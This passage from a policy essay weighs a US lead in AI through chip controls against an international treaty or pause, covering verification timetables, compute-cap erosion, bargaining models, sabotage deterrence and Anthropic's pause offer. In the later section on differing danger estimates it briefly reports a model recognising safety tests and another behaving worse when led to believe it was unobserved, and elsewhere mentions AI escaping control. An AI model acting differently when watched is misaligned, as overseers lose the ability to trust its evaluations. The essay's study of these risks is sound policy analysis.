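Anthropic cites the INF Treaty as an inspection system that took decades to build, and adds, "We don't have that long." But American and Soviet inspectors were at work in July 1988, seven months after the treaty was signed, and the United States had created its agency for the inspections only that January. They relied on satellites and earlier treaties that had taken decades of work, however, and AI inspectors would have less to build on. The draft treaty published with If Anyone Builds It points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency was founded more than a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while AI has no equivalent body.

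The simplest methods for checking an AI agreement need less than a year of development, and the most sophisticated may need five years. The world's AI computing capacity has grown by more than 300 per cent a year since 2022, according to Goldstein. If that continues, a one-year delay will leave inspectors with about four times as much computing capacity to account for.

A very optimistic timetable would add up the nine months of the Montreal talks, the two months the test ban took to enter into force and the 120 days MIRI's draft allows for registering chips. Talks that started now would then produce a working agreement in about 15 months, around March 2028. That is too late if Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, but at least six months before the earliest date in Hassabis's range.

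### How long a lead takes to build

Chip controls also work slowly. They don't remove the chips that China already has, and a shortage affects only models that developers have yet to train. The United States introduced its main controls in October 2022. Its lead over China averaged seven months from 2023 to 2025 and was about eight months in the spring of 2026, so it has hardly grown.

Suppose Chinese labs progress at a fraction *r* of the American pace. The lead then grows by 1 − *r* months every month, and going from eight months to *M* months takes (*M* − 8)/(1 − *r*) months. If the lead is still eight months in December 2026, it would reach Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months on these dates:

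| Lead | If China moves at half the American pace | If China moves at three-quarters of it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | August 2027 | April 2028 |
| 18 months | August 2028 | April 2030 |
| 24 months | August 2029 | April 2032 |

Even the middle column requires an abrupt change from the past four years, during which China has nearly kept pace. November's rule on renting chips abroad might cause part of that change. Using AI to speed up research might cause more, because if it doubled the speed of American labs but not Chinese ones, China would be moving at half the American pace.

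But faster research also raises the value of stealing its results. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. Amodei expects export controls to gain a few years at most. An 18-month lead before Hassabis's dates therefore looks possible only if the controls work much better than they have so far and security prevents such theft.

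### How better methods erode a compute cap

An agreement to cap training compute would become less effective over time, because developers could train more capable models with the same compute as their methods improved. If their methods become *g* times as efficient each year, a model that needs *C* FLOP to train today will need *C*/*gᵗ* after *t* years.

Suppose *g* is 3, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate for language models between 2012 and 2023. MIRI's draft sets a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. A model that takes that much compute to train today would take 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP after one year, 1.1 × 10²³ after two and 3.7 × 10²² after three. Three years from now, a developer could obey the ceiling and still train a model that would take 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today.

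| Yearly gain | Compute needed after three years to match a 10²⁴ FLOP model | Time until a 10²⁶ FLOP model fits under a 10²⁴ cap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 × 10²³ | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²² | 4.2 years |
| 9 times | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 2.1 years |

The last row shows what would happen if AI doubled the speed of this research, fitting two years of threefold gains into one. Real gains are less even, because some methods help only large models and some abilities get cheaper faster than others.

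If the yearly gain is threefold, governments would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year to hold abilities steady. After three years, a cluster of 16 H100s, which MIRI's draft doesn't require anyone to declare, could reach the cap in less than a month. This is the best argument for the draft's unpopular restrictions on research, since slowing the yearly gain is the only way to make a cap last for decades. The Montreal Protocol offers a partial remedy, since its members can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without a new treaty, by a two-thirds vote if necessary. The treaty published with If Anyone Builds It would similarly let a majority of its 15-member council approve a lasting change to the cap. MIRI's later draft, from November 2025, has a council of two, so the United States and China would both have to agree.

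Better methods also weaken chip controls. At the same threefold yearly rate of improvement, a Chinese lab with a tenth of an American lab's compute could match the American lab's current models in about two years without new chips, provided it learned the methods. Chip controls alone would therefore not keep today's abilities out of reach, though the American lab would have better models by then.

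### Why both sides argue from short timelines

Supporters of a democratic lead argue that a short deadline rules out a treaty. Washington can tighten export controls without anyone's permission, and even a small increase in the lead helps, whereas talks still unfinished when powerful AI arrives would not have limited anything. These supporters therefore think a government should spend its time on measures it controls.

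Supporters of an agreement reply that if a hurried lab loses control of a superintelligence, nobody can go back and negotiate. Lifland and colleagues call it "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow down, because they think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. They would prefer an industry-wide pause first and an international agreement afterwards, which avoids having to finish a treaty before the deadline. If Chinese companies did not join the pause, American ones could wait about eight months before losing their lead, which is about as long as the Montreal talks took.

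A short deadline makes both plans less likely to work, so choosing between them on that basis requires some view of what happens if each one fails. The more ambitious versions, a full treaty on MIRI's model and a two-year lead, both look unachievable by 2028, but a limit on the largest training runs or a lead of about a year might be possible.

### Could an accident speed up negotiations?

Frightened governments can negotiate quickly. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. After the Chernobyl nuclear disaster in April 1986, countries took only five months to adopt a convention requiring them to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours. But that convention did not make any reactor safer, and countries did not adopt a treaty on reactor safety until 1994. The alert channel that Trump and Xi agreed in September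 2026 is a modest measure of the same kind.

Alarm can also start a race. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and five months later President Harry Truman ordered work on the much more powerful hydrogen bomb. If a Chinese model attacked American power stations, Washington might similarly respond by speeding up its own AI development, especially if nobody could tell whether the model had escaped control or followed orders.

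In 2026, companies have responded to warnings about AI faster than governments have. On 12 September, Amodei called for an immediate slowdown and warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*). The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed the call the same day (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*), but the American and Chinese governments did not. The American government can move quickly when it wants to, as it did in June when it forced Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days.

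Waiting for an accident would still be a bad plan. The accident would have to be serious enough to alarm both governments, clearly caused by AI, and small enough for the world to recover from. It might also come late. Kanchwala cites a report that Hassabis warned in October of a serious security incident within roughly two years unless safety standards rise. By his own forecast, AGI could arrive at about the same time.

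### Does preparing now keep the option open?

An accident would help negotiations most if the two governments already had something to sign. The ozone negotiators already had a convention and years of research. Before an AI accident happens, negotiators could test inspection methods on a few data centres, start registering chips and draft the rules for a pause. Anthropic points out that such rules would have to specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who judges disputes. None of these steps would commit either country to pausing. In the optimistic timetable above, a finished chip register would save four months, and an agreed draft would probably save more.

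Amodei wrote in June that visible risks, AI's early economic effects and a public backlash had made policymakers more willing than usual to act on AI. Until then, he and other safety advocates had concentrated on measures that "preserve optionality", such as disclosure laws and export controls. He now thinks these are not enough.

If Anyone Builds It considers a similar approach for whole countries, which could take smaller steps that keep a halt possible without yet imposing one. It advises against this, arguing that the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late. The objection is serious because a halt becomes harder to verify and the option becomes less valuable the longer governments wait.

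Preparation takes few resources and is still worthwhile unless the shortest forecasts are right, and a chip register would help enforce export controls even if no treaty followed. But preparation needs a deadline or an agreed trigger, because governments could otherwise keep preparing until a halt was no longer enforceable. They have roughly two years to set one if Hassabis's forecast is right, but may have only months if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027.

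## Does building a lead make an agreement easier or harder to reach?

Supporters of a democratic lead often describe it as the first stage of a plan that ends in common rules. If they are right, the United States loses little by starting with chip controls and negotiating later. Critics think pursuing a lead would prevent an agreement, either by frightening China into racing harder or by giving the United States a reason never to stop racing.

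### Bargaining from strength

In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic called a lead a "fundamental prerequisite" for getting favourable terms from authoritarian states. It expects engagement with China on AI safety to go best while the United States has a large advantage, and thinks a lead would also give Washington leverage on trade and other disputes.

Amodei's 2024 essay, which Tegmark quotes in *The Hopium Wars*, describes how a lead might produce an agreement. A coalition of democracies would use AI to gain military superiority and would share AI's benefits with its supporters. As more countries joined, those outside would become isolated. Eventually even the coalition's worst adversaries would be better off giving up the competition than having to "fight a superior foe". Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that gave other countries civilian nuclear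 technology.

A simple model shows how a lead can affect such a bargain. Suppose a race ends in disaster for both countries with probability *q*. Otherwise the United States wins with probability *w*, and the winner gets a prize worth 1. Racing is then worth (1 − *q*)*w* to the United States and (1 − *q*)(1 − *w*) to China. A halt avoids the disaster and lets them divide the same prize. Each country will accept any share at least as large as its expected payoff from racing. The table assumes a 20 per cent chance of disaster.

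| US chance of winning a race | Smallest share the US would accept | Largest US share China would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 70% | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| 90% | 0.72 | 0.92 |

With a bigger lead, the United States gets better terms, but the range of acceptable deals always has a width of *q*, the chance of disaster. A lead also rules out some deals, since the United States would accept an equal split in the first row but not in the other two.

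However, a lead could help if it settled the two countries' disagreement about who would win. If the United States puts its chances at 90 per cent and China puts its own at 50, they will demand shares of at least 0.72 and 0.40. These add up to more than 1, so no deal is possible. An obvious American lead might persuade Beijing to lower its estimate. A lead of eight months is probably not obvious enough when Chinese newspapers put the gap at 3 per cent.

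### Why either side might refuse

The model assumes that the countries can divide the benefits of a halt however they like. They could share medicines or chips, but a halt would leave the United States with better AI models and far more computing power. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique of a proposal to deter AI races, argues that neither country seems likely to be content with inferiority. China has made clear that it wants to match or overtake the United States in science and technology.

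States have sometimes agreed to remain weaker than their rivals. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted a battleship fleet three-fifths the size of the American or British one. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. But the ratio angered Japanese nationalists, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. The treaty lasted about 14 years, which would be a long pause for AI, but Japan would not have agreed to it without a concession on something it cared about.

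China would also have to believe that the United States would keep its side of the agreement after getting further ahead. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, finds it hard to imagine any promise that would bind the United States once it was dominant, because other countries could no longer put pressure on it. One possibility he mentions is to build AI that refuses to help overthrow foreign governments and blocks attempts to create a version without that rule, but he doubts that Washington would accept such a strict constraint. Amodei's offer to share AI's benefits with countries that stop competing has the same problem, since those countries would depend on the coalition to keep sharing.

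The leading country might not want a deal. A lead of about eight months already made Trump reluctant to add guardrails, and a lead of two years seems unlikely to make him more willing. Anthropic's better scenario for 2028 includes leverage over Beijing on AI governance, but Anthropic does not say what the United States would ask for or give up.

### Tegmark and the security dilemma

In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety look threatening to another, which responds in kind. An American official may see chip controls as a way to gain time for safety research, while a Chinese official sees a rival trying to cripple an important industry as it builds a technology with military uses. Neither can be sure of the other's intentions, so a sincere plan to slow down later looks much like a plan to dominate.

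Tegmark argues that if the West pursues the entente, China is virtually certain to race too, and both will neglect safety to win. He calls this a suicide race rather than an arms race because he thinks developers are closer to building AI that matches humans at nearly all mental tasks than to knowing how to control it.

If he is right about the danger, a lead is also worth much less in negotiations, because a country has little leverage in threatening to continue a race that would probably destroy it. With a 90 per cent chance of disaster, the smallest share the United States would accept in the model is 0.05 if it has an even chance of winning and 0.09 if it is nearly certain to win.

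The evidence that a Western lead provokes a Chinese race is mixed. China has invested heavily in making its own chips, as the theory predicts, but Anthropic points out that the main programmes began years before the export controls. After four years of controls, there are also no clear signs of a national race to superintelligence. Tegmark's phrase "virtually guarantees" is therefore too strong. But Chinese leaders might respond differently if they came to share the American companies' view of what superintelligence could do.

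Tegmark's alternative is a set of national safety standards like those for jet engines, which regulators approve only if their failure rate is below 0.0001 per cent an hour. He wants developers of human-level AI to meet a similar numerical standard, even if that takes another couple of decades. National standards would avoid the security dilemma, since a country that limits its own companies threatens nobody, but they would not help much if only one country adopted them. Tegmark wrote that "the only winning move is not to play", and one reader replied that the winning move is agreement.

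### The threat of sabotage

A lead might also be unsafe to pursue because of how other states could respond. In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that no great power would stand by while a rival built superintelligence. The rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the superintelligence, and the result could be just as bad for its neighbours if it lost control. Other states would therefore have a strong motive to sabotage the project first.

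Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a standoff in which rivals threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Unlike nuclear retaliation, sabotage would come before the rival succeeded. An attacker might begin by secretly spoiling a training run, then move on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb data centres. They think today's projects are vulnerable because frontier training needs huge, hot buildings that are hard to bury, and because most labs have poor security.

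In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) present deterrence as a route to an agreement. States would discuss which activities they would not tolerate, agree on a set of escalating responses and add inspections over time. Their main example of an intolerable activity is a large fleet of AIs doing AI research without humans. A government that expected sabotage would have a reason to let inspectors in, and states that could disrupt cheating would be able to enforce a later treaty.

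If this is right, a moderate lead may be safe, but a rival has more reason to attack as the lead comes closer to being decisive. *2028* treats an overwhelming American advantage as "a powerful deterrent to aggression", but the prospect of one could provoke a rival that expected to lose everything once the advantage was complete.

### Can sabotage keep the peace?

Critics doubt that the threat would work. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney note that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, so a country can respond to it, while nothing so clear marks the point at which an AI project becomes intolerable. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can deter too. American generals have said they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But everyone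 would notice a national blackout, whereas the automation of research comes in small steps and is already well under way at Anthropic.

MIRI makes the related objection that a line at fully automated research comes about as late as possible. If the last stage took only days or weeks, a foreign government might not detect it in time. Hendrycks and Khoja say that, according to most projections, this stage would last months to years. They add that inspections could support an earlier line if necessary. MIRI finds this circular, because a government would need inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but would need to make the threat to get inspections.

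Sabotage might also delay a project without stopping it. Engineers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. MIRI cites an estimate that the Stuxnet attack affected only 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In war games about superintelligence, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, but a MIRI analyst had never seen the sabotage stop development altogether. War games are weak evidence about real wars, though these results match what happened in Iran.

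In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that the threat of sabotage would discourage anyone. They argue that a country loses its project whether it stops the project itself or a rival destroys it, so it might as well continue and see whether the sabotage works. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still make racing more expensive, because the racing country would have to spend heavily on protection, and that doing so would reveal its intentions. They also say that the danger of a mistaken attack comes from the race itself, and that rules about sabotage would reduce that danger.

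That last reply is only partly convincing. A race would create some risk of attack in any case, but a government that planned for sabotage and announced it as policy might become more willing to attack on poor evidence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack, missiles would be the only threat left, and the standoff would be far less stable.

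Delaney estimates a 25 per cent chance that this kind of deterrence will slow AI by at least six months. This is the product of three probabilities: a 70 per cent chance that China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 per cent chance that Chinese sabotage is then effective, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States then backs down. These figures are essentially guesses, and the total is sensitive to small changes in them. Raising each by ten points would give 39 per cent. Even a 25 per cent chance is high enough to matter to anyone planning a two-year lead.

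MIRI's own draft treaty would let members bomb a rogue data centre, so it doesn't object to all threats. But it wants the line for them drawn much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can observe. This is more practical than judging a foreign model's abilities, but it would make many more projects legitimate targets.

Some researchers at RAND, an American think tank, would rely less on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) also emphasises resilience. It blames an all-out race on the belief that whoever builds AGI first will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. During the Cold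 War, missiles that could survive a first strike reduced the pressure to shoot first. A country that expected to withstand its rival's AI would similarly have less reason to race or attack, but nobody knows how to prepare for a superintelligence.

### Anthropic's offer to slow down

In June, three weeks after Anthropic called for a 12-to-24-month lead, the Anthropic Institute wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if others at or near the frontier also did so and developers could verify one another's compliance. Anthropic said one lab could pause alone immediately, but this would mainly change which company was in front. It promised to help build systems to verify a pause, to hold discussions with policymakers, researchers, civil society and other companies, and to publish the results.

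This is weaker than a commitment, because "we expect" leaves the company free to decide otherwise and the offer depends on a verification system that does not exist. It is still notable, because in January the company's chief executive had dismissed the idea of stopping.

The call for a lead and the offer to pause are compatible in principle, because someone could want the United States to stay ahead until a pause can be verified and then pause. In May, Anthropic also presented its lead as an aid to safety talks with China.

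In practice the two plans are hard to combine. Every frontier lab in the May paper's better scenario is American, while the June statement says a meaningful pause needs several labs at or near the frontier "in multiple countries". The more America succeeded in building a lead, the fewer foreign labs would be close enough to the frontier to take part in a pause. American labs could then pause alone and use up some of their lead, but Anthropic does not say how far behind a Chinese lab must be before its cooperation stops mattering. None of the three policies Anthropic requested in May would build an inspection system or offer China anything in return for accepting one.

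Six days after the June statement, Amodei published the essay proposing a coalition of democracies. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes how the essay portrays AI as a strategic weapon wielded by states. A Chinese official who read both the statement and the essay would have had trouble telling whether the company saw China as a partner in a pause or as the reason not to pause.

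Goldstein criticised the offer as an "extremely complex process of AI arms control" and argued that the race can't slow down. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* suggested that the massive infrastructure behind frontier AI would complicate monitoring, although large data centres are the easiest part to monitor.

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted by Willison (2026), accused Anthropic of doing the opposite of what it recommended by using its own best model for frontier research. Howard does not want a slowdown, but he said a company that does want one could promise not to use the top model for this research, while giving everyone else access to it. He thought this would stop the frontier from advancing. His complaint about Anthropic's conduct is stronger than his solution, because another lab, possibly Chinese, could use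 the model to build a better one.

People who want a treaty have reason to welcome Anthropic's offer, since Anthropic accepts that labs in different countries should stop together. But the offer comes very late by MIRI's standards. MIRI wants governments to impose limits before anyone can automate AI research, while Anthropic would continue development until a pause could be verified.

Amodei's September call for an immediate slowdown brought him closer to the treaty group. Nolan's *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026) reports that he also gave outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic's safety practices. That could become a small part of a verification system, though it covers only one company. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that putting a slowdown into practice would be harder than agreeing on the need for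 one. Policymakers had mixed reactions, according to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*.

Supporters of a lead have always promised that American companies would slow down while they were ahead. It is too early to say whether the companies are doing so. In its October assessment, METR still found that Anthropic's progress had sped up, though the assessment may not capture a change only a few weeks old.

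### What nuclear history suggests

The United States has negotiated over nuclear weapons from a monopoly, from a large lead and from rough equality.

| Year | Proposal or agreement | Balance at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Baruch Plan for international control of nuclear energy | Only the United States had the bomb | The Soviet Union refused |
| 1963 | Partial nuclear test ban | The United States had almost seven times as many warheads | Testing continued underground |
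| 1972 | First limits on long-range missiles | The Soviet Union had more missiles and the United States more warheads | Both froze their numbers of missile launchers |
| 1987 | INF Treaty | The Soviet Union had more missiles of this type | Both destroyed theirs |

The failure of the Baruch Plan is the most worrying evidence against the argument that a lead brings bargaining power. The United States offered to give up its bombs, but only after an international authority had taken control of dangerous nuclear work everywhere. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. It feared being locked into second place, continued its own programme and tested a bomb three years later. But Stalin might have refused any plan that let inspectors into the country, so the American monopoly may not have caused the failure.

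The missile talks of 1969 to 1972 suggest that catching up can make a country more willing to accept limits. President Lyndon Johnson proposed talks in 1967, when the United States was still well ahead in long-range missiles. Soviet leaders took more than a year to agree, and the talks opened in November 1969, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in land-based missiles. Part of the delay was because Johnson postponed the talks after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia.

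So American superiority came before one successful agreement and one failure, and limits on arsenal size came only with rough equality. Four cases can't establish a rule. AI also differs from nuclear weapons. Each superpower could destroy the other whether it had 5,000 warheads or 10,000, but an advantage in AI might keep growing in value, which would make a leader less willing to stop and a follower more anxious to catch up.

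The INF Treaty is the best precedent for combining the two strategies. In 1979 NATO announced that it would place 572 new American missiles in Europe and offered to negotiate limits on them. The Soviet Union walked out of the talks when the missiles arrived, but it later agreed to abolish the whole category. It destroyed 1,846 missiles, and the United States destroyed 846. The combination of pressure and an open offer worked, but it took eight years, raised tensions dangerously and might have failed without Gorbachev.

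### Combining the two strategies

A similar plan for AI would keep the export controls and publish the terms on which the United States would halt. For example, Washington could offer to ban training runs above a stated size once inspectors were working in both countries. It could also offer to sell China advanced chips for data centres that admitted inspectors. If Beijing refused, the controls would stay in place.

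Some measures serve both strategies, while others help one at the expense of the other.

| Measure | Effect on a lead | Effect on an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | Helps to catch smugglers | Gives inspectors a register |
| Export controls | Slow Chinese labs | Give Washington something to offer, but encourage China to make its own chips |
| Protecting models from theft | Keeps a thief from erasing the lead | Makes cheating harder, but hides progress from the other side |
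| Underground data centres | Protect training from attack | Make inspection harder and look like preparation for a race |
| Faster development | Extends the lead | Leaves less time for talks |

The conflict over security is especially awkward. Delaney suggests that supporters of mutual sabotage should not seek the highest level of cybersecurity, so that each country can see and disrupt the other's projects. Supporters of a lead do want that level of security. An agreement with inspections could allow both good security and some visibility, but mutual sabotage only works if projects remain vulnerable. Delaney recommends research on verification and alignment whichever approach governments choose.

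China's willingness to sign would depend as much on the terms as on the offer itself. A halt that froze each country at its present level would keep China behind. An equal ceiling, set near the current American frontier, would give China a reason to sign, because its companies could catch up before they had to stop. The United States would lose its lead in models but keep its larger stock of chips. Supporters of a lead would dislike this, but a lead is useful in negotiations only if the United States can trade it for something. MIRI's ceiling also applies equally to both countries, though it is far lower.

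Waiting for a longer lead before making the offer would probably take too long. If Chinese labs moved at half the American pace from December 2026, the American lead would reach 18 months in August 2028. Under the optimistic 15-month timetable for an agreement, talks that began then would produce a working system in November 2029, just after Hassabis's range for AGI ends. Talks that began now could finish in March 2028. At the same Chinese pace, the American lead would have grown to more than 15 months by then, so negotiating early need not mean giving up the lead.

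The main risk for supporters of a lead is that Washington would trade the chip controls for something else, such as lower tariffs or larger purchases of soybeans. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring that the controls be relaxed only in exchange for inspections. Anthropic cannot offer that exchange itself, because the government sets the controls and the company can promise only to slow its own work.

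## Do the two sides disagree about verification, China and time, or about the danger itself?

People can prefer a democratic lead to an agreement for different reasons. Someone who expects China to cheat might support an agreement once inspections were good enough, but someone who expects companies to keep superintelligence under control would see little need for one, however good the inspections. One way to find out which disagreement produces the split is to look at what people on each side say would change their minds.

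Some of the argument is a misunderstanding. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, Alexander parodies an opponent who keeps attacking a pause by America alone while a supporter keeps proposing one that also binds China. Alexander writes that almost nobody wants America to pause alone. David Krueger, an AI researcher who spoke at recent protests for a pause, wants a conditional pause agreed to first by company leaders, then by the United States and China, then by everyone else. Alexander would rather debate whether China would refuse such an agreement, or sign it and secretly cheat.

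### What would change their minds?

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that much stronger action would require "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today" and enough detail about the danger to write sensible rules. He had some of that evidence by June, when he wrote that Claude Mythos Preview had proved that AI models were now tools of strategic consequence, and he moved from asking for disclosure laws to mandatory tests. In September he called for an immediate slowdown, and Fortune reported that he and Altman were going to the United Nations to ask for oversight of AI.

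No government had built an inspection system in the meantime, and Amodei still warned that Chinese companies might pull ahead. He therefore most likely changed his position because he had come to see the danger as greater or closer. But he asked companies to slow down, which is much less than asking for a treaty. Anthropic's June offer of a pause still depended on verification, so better inspections would probably move him further toward a treaty.

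Tegmark's conditions are about safety and public consent. In Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a recorded debate from late 2025, he said a company should have to convince independent experts with no financial stake that it could keep a very powerful system under control, much as drug companies have to test their medicines. A company that passed could go ahead, and the test does not depend on what China does.

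Scher and his colleagues at MIRI would also lift their proposed halt mainly in response to evidence that alignment works. Scher says researchers might need a lot of time to learn how to build AI safely. He doesn't say what would persuade him to support a race, but proof that they could learn this in a few months would remove much of his case against one.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that very costly measures need better evidence and a broader consensus. But in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he says the current path is likely to kill everyone. He criticises Amodei for not even proposing that governments build the capacity to slow AI down later. Like Amodei, he thinks America should not sell chips to China.

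The whole dispute would be unimportant if the world were heading only for a few impressive AI innovations in the 2040s. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that, in that case, "I'm wrong about everything". He contributed some of the writing to Plan A, an AI Futures Project scenario in which the United States and China agree to regulate AI together and delay superintelligence until 2040.

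Tegmark's opponent in the debate was Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Ball objects that nobody can define superintelligence well enough to ban it without also banning useful systems. He also argues that researchers would have to build much of a superintelligent system to find out whether it was safe, so a ban would leave that work to a government-approved monopoly, which might be dangerous too. In an interview with Wiblin, he says democratic governments are meant to respond to what the public wants. This suggests that visible harm and public pressure would change his mind more than a theoretical argument.

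Most of these conditions are about how dangerous AI is, which is some evidence that the two sides disagree mainly about the danger itself. Another explanation may be that people find it easier to say what would prove a technology safe than what would prove a foreign government trustworthy.

### Where each person stands

In the table, S marks a view the person has stated, and I marks one inferred from their other statements. Amodei's row gives his views as of January 2026. The dates refer to different milestones, from a superhuman AI researcher (Kokotajlo) to superintelligence (Ball).

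| Person | Could inspectors check an agreement? | Would China accept limits? | How soon is the danger? | Chance of losing control | Harm from authoritarian control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | Yes for large sites, hardly for research (S) | Yes, if its leaders understood the danger (S) | A race leaves only months for safety work (S) | Very high with current methods (S) | Serious, but less urgent (I) |
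| Amodei | There is no real means of enforcement (S) | No (S) | Perhaps 1–2 years (S) | Real, but not the default (S) | Could be worldwide and permanent (S) |
| Tegmark | Well enough (I) | Yes, out of self-interest (S) | Before anyone knows how to control it (S) | Very high without safety standards (S) | Secondary, because nobody would be in control (I) |
| Zvi | Well enough to prepare for one (I) | Perhaps, if America were less hostile (I) | Less than 10% by the end of 2027 (S) | High on the current path (S) | Real, but secondary (I) |
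| Alexander | Yes, for about 98.5% of chips (S) | Plausibly, because it is behind (S) | Possibly the late 2020s or early 2030s (S) | High without a plan (I) | A strong reason to stay ahead for now (S) |
| Kokotajlo | Yes (S) | Plausibly (S) | Probably 2027 (S) | High at the current pace (I) | A main danger, whoever has the power (I) |
| Ball | Doubtful (I) | Doubts that countries would cooperate (S) | Very likely within 20 years (S) | Very low (S) | Also worries about companies (S) |

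Expectations about timing don't clearly separate the two sides. Amodei and Kokotajlo disagree about strategy, but both think the danger could be very close. Ball, who opposes a ban, expects superintelligence later than either of them. Fear of dictators doesn't clearly separate the sides either. According to a 2025 post on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, people who take superintelligence seriously want to win the race with China because they don't want dictators to have it. Alexander now supports a deal with China anyway.

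The disagreement about China is larger. Amodei expects China to keep developing AI whatever democracies do. In the Plan A scenario, Chinese leaders also fear social disruption and loss of control, and they would gain from an agreement that kept both sides level because they are behind. Alexander finds this plausible, although he wrote in 2025 that the Chinese "don't really believe in" superintelligence. If he was right then, Chinese leaders would have to change their minds about superintelligence before they saw much reason to stop it.

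Estimates of the chance of losing control of AI best match people's preferred strategies. Most people who think the chance is high want an agreement, or at least preparation for one. Amodei gave a lower estimate and supported a lead, while Ball gave a very low one and opposed a ban. When the host of the debate asked Ball for a probability of doom, he answered 0.01 per cent. He later wrote that he had made the number up because he considers the question unserious, so his answer is useful only as a sign that he thinks the risk is low.

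Seven well-known people are not a representative sample, and someone who already prefers a strategy may choose estimates that support it. People who agree about the danger can also still disagree about policy. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a 2023 debate, hosted by Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism, in which everyone thought AI was dangerous and might even destroy the world. The participants disagreed about what a pause meant, whether it was possible and whether it would help.

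A survey could separate these explanations if AI safety researchers each estimated the chance of losing control and the chance that an agreement would work, and named their preferred strategy. An estimate of the chance of catastrophe alone would not be enough, because two researchers could give the same number and disagree about China.

### Why estimates of the danger differ

Amodei thinks the usual argument for expecting disaster assumes that an AI would pursue one narrow goal with total determination. He says Anthropic's researchers have found that models instead pick up many humanlike motives and personalities from the human writing they learn from, and that later training strengthens some of these. More than a decade of work on AI has also made him distrust predictions of its behaviour from first principles. On this view, a company can shape a model's character, look inside the model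 for problems and correct what it finds.

He doesn't claim that this always works. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised during some of its safety evaluations that it was being tested. In another experiment, a model behaved worse after researchers altered its internal workings to make it believe that nobody was evaluating it. A company could therefore test a dangerous model and wrongly conclude that it was safe.

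Yudkowsky, whom Zvi quotes, replies that a superintelligence with a hundred goals would be just as dangerous as one whose only goal was to make paperclips. Zvi adds that power is useful for almost any goal, and he expects the humanlike complexity of today's models to fade as they become more capable. Amodei accepts that models stay coherent over longer tasks as they improve, which gives Zvi's prediction some support. But neither side can settle the question by experiment, since Amodei's evidence comes from models much weaker than the ones they are arguing about.

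The two groups also disagree about who has to prove what. Harlan Stewart, another critic Zvi quotes, points out that in 2023 Anthropic said it should assume it might be in a pessimistic scenario unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise. By January 2026 Amodei wanted stronger evidence of danger before much stronger action. Stewart calls this a reversal of the burden of proof. The comparison is not quite fair, because the 2023 statement was about how Anthropic itself should act and Amodei was writing mainly about what governments should force on everyone. Still, two people who both put the risk at 20 per cent could disagree about whether a company may build superintelligence before showing it can control it.

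### How the danger changes the choice

A simple calculation shows how much each factor could matter. Suppose outcomes are scored from 0 (the worst possible) to 1 (the best), and a working agreement scores 0.9, a failed attempt at one scores 0.2 and the lead-first path scores *L*. If an agreement has a chance *p* of working, attempting one is worth 0.9*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) on average. This exceeds *L* when *p* exceeds (*L* − 0.2)/0.7. These figures are illustrative, and nobody in the debate has endorsed them.

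Someone who thinks a lead would probably turn out well might set *L* at 0.7. An agreement would then need more than a 71 per cent chance of working to be worth attempting. For someone who expects a race to end in disaster and sets *L* at 0.25, the chance would only need to exceed 7 per cent. If both give an agreement a 30 per cent chance, the first will choose a lead and the second an agreement, even though they agree about verification, China and time.

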